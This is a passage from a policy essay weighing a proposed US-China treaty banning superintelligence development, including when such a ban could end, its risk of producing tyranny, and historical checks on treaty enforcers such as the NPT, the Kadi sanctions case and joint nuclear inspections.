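Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored development project, and they might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. The MIRI team thinks a five-year pause could reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

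The treaty's fifteen articles include none of these conditions. Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration, and either founding power could block any relaxation of the limits. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but it could not change anything. China could therefore keep the ban in force even if every other government, including the American one, wanted to end it.

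The conditions would also be hard to meet. The ban would restrict researchers to building their record on systems far weaker than superintelligence, so a sceptic could always say that their methods might fail on superintelligence itself. The ban could become permanent because nobody could prove that ending it was safe. The Statement on Superintelligence has a similar problem, because it doesn't say who would decide whether scientific consensus and public support existed.

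Restrictions on research can last a long time. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment of its creation, and that principle still applies eighty years later. The United States also classed encryption as a military technology and restricted its export, but it largely lifted these controls in 1996. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for restricting AI research. One reason the encryption controls ended sooner is that companies badly wanted to sell encryption, while few had any use for bomb designs. AI companies would press even harder to end a ban, so the ban may be more likely to end too early than too late.

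The two powers could also lift the ban only for themselves. Their Council could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent, so it could legalize the joint cheating described above by approving a joint American and Chinese project while keeping the limits on other countries. The two could present this as the cautious, monitored project that the drafters recommend.

### Is the danger worth accepting?

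Bostrom has made the most general argument for accepting some of this danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will at some point almost certainly bring devastation unless humanity has much better preventive policing, much stronger global governance, or both. States would have to watch everyone if individuals could cause the disaster, but an authority able to restrain states might be enough if only states could cause it. A ban that relies on finding large clusters of chips is closer to the second case, but would move towards the first if home computers became powerful enough to train a superintelligence.

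Bostrom argues that such an authority needs only the power to prevent catastrophes, and does not have to make states cooperate on anything else. He also thinks it would be risky to wait for clear evidence, because the authority could take years to build and there might be only days of warning. But he accepts that a captured world government could end political progress, since no rival system would be left to show a better way. He does not decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats his idea as a remedy for every danger, but a reader replied that Bostrom discusses its disadvantages himself and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk.

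Scher and colleagues at MIRI think an unregulated race is more likely than a ban to end in authoritarian rule. They admit that a government could abuse the power to track chips, monitor training runs and watch researchers. But if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with unrivalled power and little public oversight. Scher's team would limit abuse of the ban through shared control, narrow powers and transparency, but the United States would not share control if it enforced the ban as a hegemon.

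The MIRI team's comparison holds only if the owners can control the superintelligence, which the team thinks is unlikely with current methods. They see extinction as the main danger of a race, and dictatorship as a smaller part of the case for a ban. People who expect superintelligence to be easy to control should give the argument about dictatorship more weight.

The risk of tyranny worth accepting from a ban depends on how dangerous the race to superintelligence is and how well the ban works. Suppose the race has a 10% chance of ending in extinction or permanent tyranny, and someone considers both equally bad. A ban that always prevented the race would be worth having as long as its own chance of producing a permanent tyranny was no more than 10%. If the ban failed half the time, the limit would fall to 5%. People who think the race is safer would accept less risk from a ban.

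Kant would have objected to a world ruler even as a way to prevent disaster. In the *First Supplement* he argued that separate states, though always at risk of war, were better than a single universal monarchy. Laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a peace based on a balance between lively competitors to one based on everyone's weakness. Satellites and computers have made it easier to govern from a distance, so a modern despotism might be less likely to collapse than he expected, which would make it worse. But Kant objected to merging states under one power. He accepted a federation that prevented war, so he might have accepted a treaty that left its members independent in everything except superintelligence.

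Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has made a religious version of the argument against world government. According to *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a post on his friend Joe Lonsdale's blog, he told the *New York Times* that people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance". He thinks the Antichrist, the great deceiver of Christian prophecy, would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found the same fear of a one-world state. Fortune (2026) describes his view as a choice between such a state, aligned with the Antichrist, and a collapse if it fails. He doesn't reject all cooperation between countries, and the Hoover Institution credits him with calling for "balanced globalization".

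Thiel extended the argument in July 2026 with "The Pope and the Antichrist", an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe for the religious journal *First Things* (National Catholic Reporter). They imagine the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and uses dangers such as AI to justify sweeping powers. They think people like Yudkowsky are unwittingly helping such a ruler by promoting worldwide treaties and AI moratoriums, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*.

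In remarks quoted by Arc Magazine, Thiel worries that people who are terrified of war will accept peace on any terms, without looking closely at them. The magazine's writer disputes his reading of the Bible verse he cites, but Thiel's political point doesn't depend on religion. A frightened government might well sign the MIRI draft without noticing that two other governments could rewrite it.

Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's theory is very convenient for him, since his investments benefit from weak regulation. He also says it ends the debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a rule in good faith with people who think its supporters serve the Antichrist. Thiel's interests don't show that he is wrong, but his fear has been a poor predictor of what treaties lead to. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had international inspectors since 1997 without becoming a government. His warning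 has some force because a ban on superintelligence would need stronger enforcement than that, but he also has to allow for the chance that a race to build superintelligence would produce a world ruler.

A more practical complaint from countries outside the enforcing group is that the ban would freeze the current ranking of states. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the NPT system "nuclear apartheid". Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Under the MIRI draft, both could keep their existing chips and models, subject to monitoring, while the Council could limit the production of new chips, which would leave countries that started late with little chance of catching up.

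Such countries would probably fare worse in a race, because whoever built a controllable superintelligence first would have the motive and the means to stop everyone else from getting one. The complaint is therefore a better reason to change the terms of the ban than to reject it. Countries that stayed behind would want access to computing, a share in any later project and a vote on when the ban ended. They would also want more than promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it.

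### Checks that have worked elsewhere, and their limits

Expiry dates give weaker parties something to bargain with. The NPT's members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In return, states without nuclear weapons obtained promises of a complete ban on nuclear tests and negotiations to end the production of material for bombs. Governments began signing the test ban in 1996, but it has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The negotiations on bomb material have not produced a treaty. Because the NPT no longer needed renewal, the states without nuclear weapons had lost their best means of pressure.

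An expiry date also helps only if people know what they are renewing. The 2001 Patriot Act put a time limit on a power that the US National Security Agency later used to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the power several times before Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, revealed the collection in 2013. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

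It would be safer to put an expiry date on the enforcer's powers, such as the right to take protective action, than on the ban itself, because governments might spend the ban's last few years preparing to race. A vote of all the parties could renew the powers, so that no single government could close the inspectorate as Russia closed the UN panel on North Korea.

Rotating seats give other countries a limited voice. Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats rotate among countries elected for two years. In March 2003 six of these members, including Mexico, Chile and Pakistan, would not commit themselves to the American-backed resolution on Iraq. The United States could not count on the nine votes it needed, even if France did not use its veto, and it invaded without the resolution. Governments can also buy these votes. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American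 aid to a country rose by 59% on average when it joined the Council, and by more in years of important diplomatic events.

Courts have had more success, at least in protecting individuals. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Governments had to freeze his assets, though he had no hearing and saw no evidence. The European Union's highest court could not overrule the Security Council, but in 2008 it struck down the EU regulation that applied the sanctions to him, because the EU had given him no chance to defend himself. The EU listed him again, and its courts ruled for him again in 2010 and 2013.

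Cases like Kadi's threatened to force European governments to choose between their duties to the UN and their duties to their own courts. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, when the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless the committee agrees unanimously to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after listing him.

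Judges could do the same for companies and researchers under the ban. A Brazilian university that could not get permission for a training run could appeal to someone other than the American and Chinese governments. The run could stay on hold while judges considered the case, so an appeal would not give a violator time to finish. Court review would offer much less protection against a bombing, because the judgment would come afterwards. Court review would also require governments to show judges some of their secret evidence, which they refused to do in Kadi's case.

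Inspections are harder to abuse when no single government controls them. After the spying scandal in Iraq, the Security Council created a new inspectorate in December 1999. Governments had lent most of the old inspectorate's staff and paid their salaries, but the new inspectors were UN employees who could not take instructions from their governments. They found no active nuclear or biological programme in Iraq and asked for more time. The new rules protected their independence but could not prevent the invasion of Iraq.

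Brazil and Argentina may offer the most useful model for two rival enforcers. Both had secret nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they founded a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. The IAEA checks the same sites, which makes it hard for the two countries to excuse each other's violations. Neither has built a bomb, although both were already turning away from nuclear weapons when they set up the agency. The outside check is limited, however. In 2004 Brazil would not let IAEA inspectors see all of its centrifuges, saying it had to protect their design, and the IAEA settled for a partial view.

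Under a ban run by the United States and China, a similar third group of inspectors could enter both countries' data centres and report to every member. That would make a joint project much harder to hide. Both powers would have to agree to the inspections, however, and if they followed the nuclear powers' example, they would exclude their most sensitive sites.
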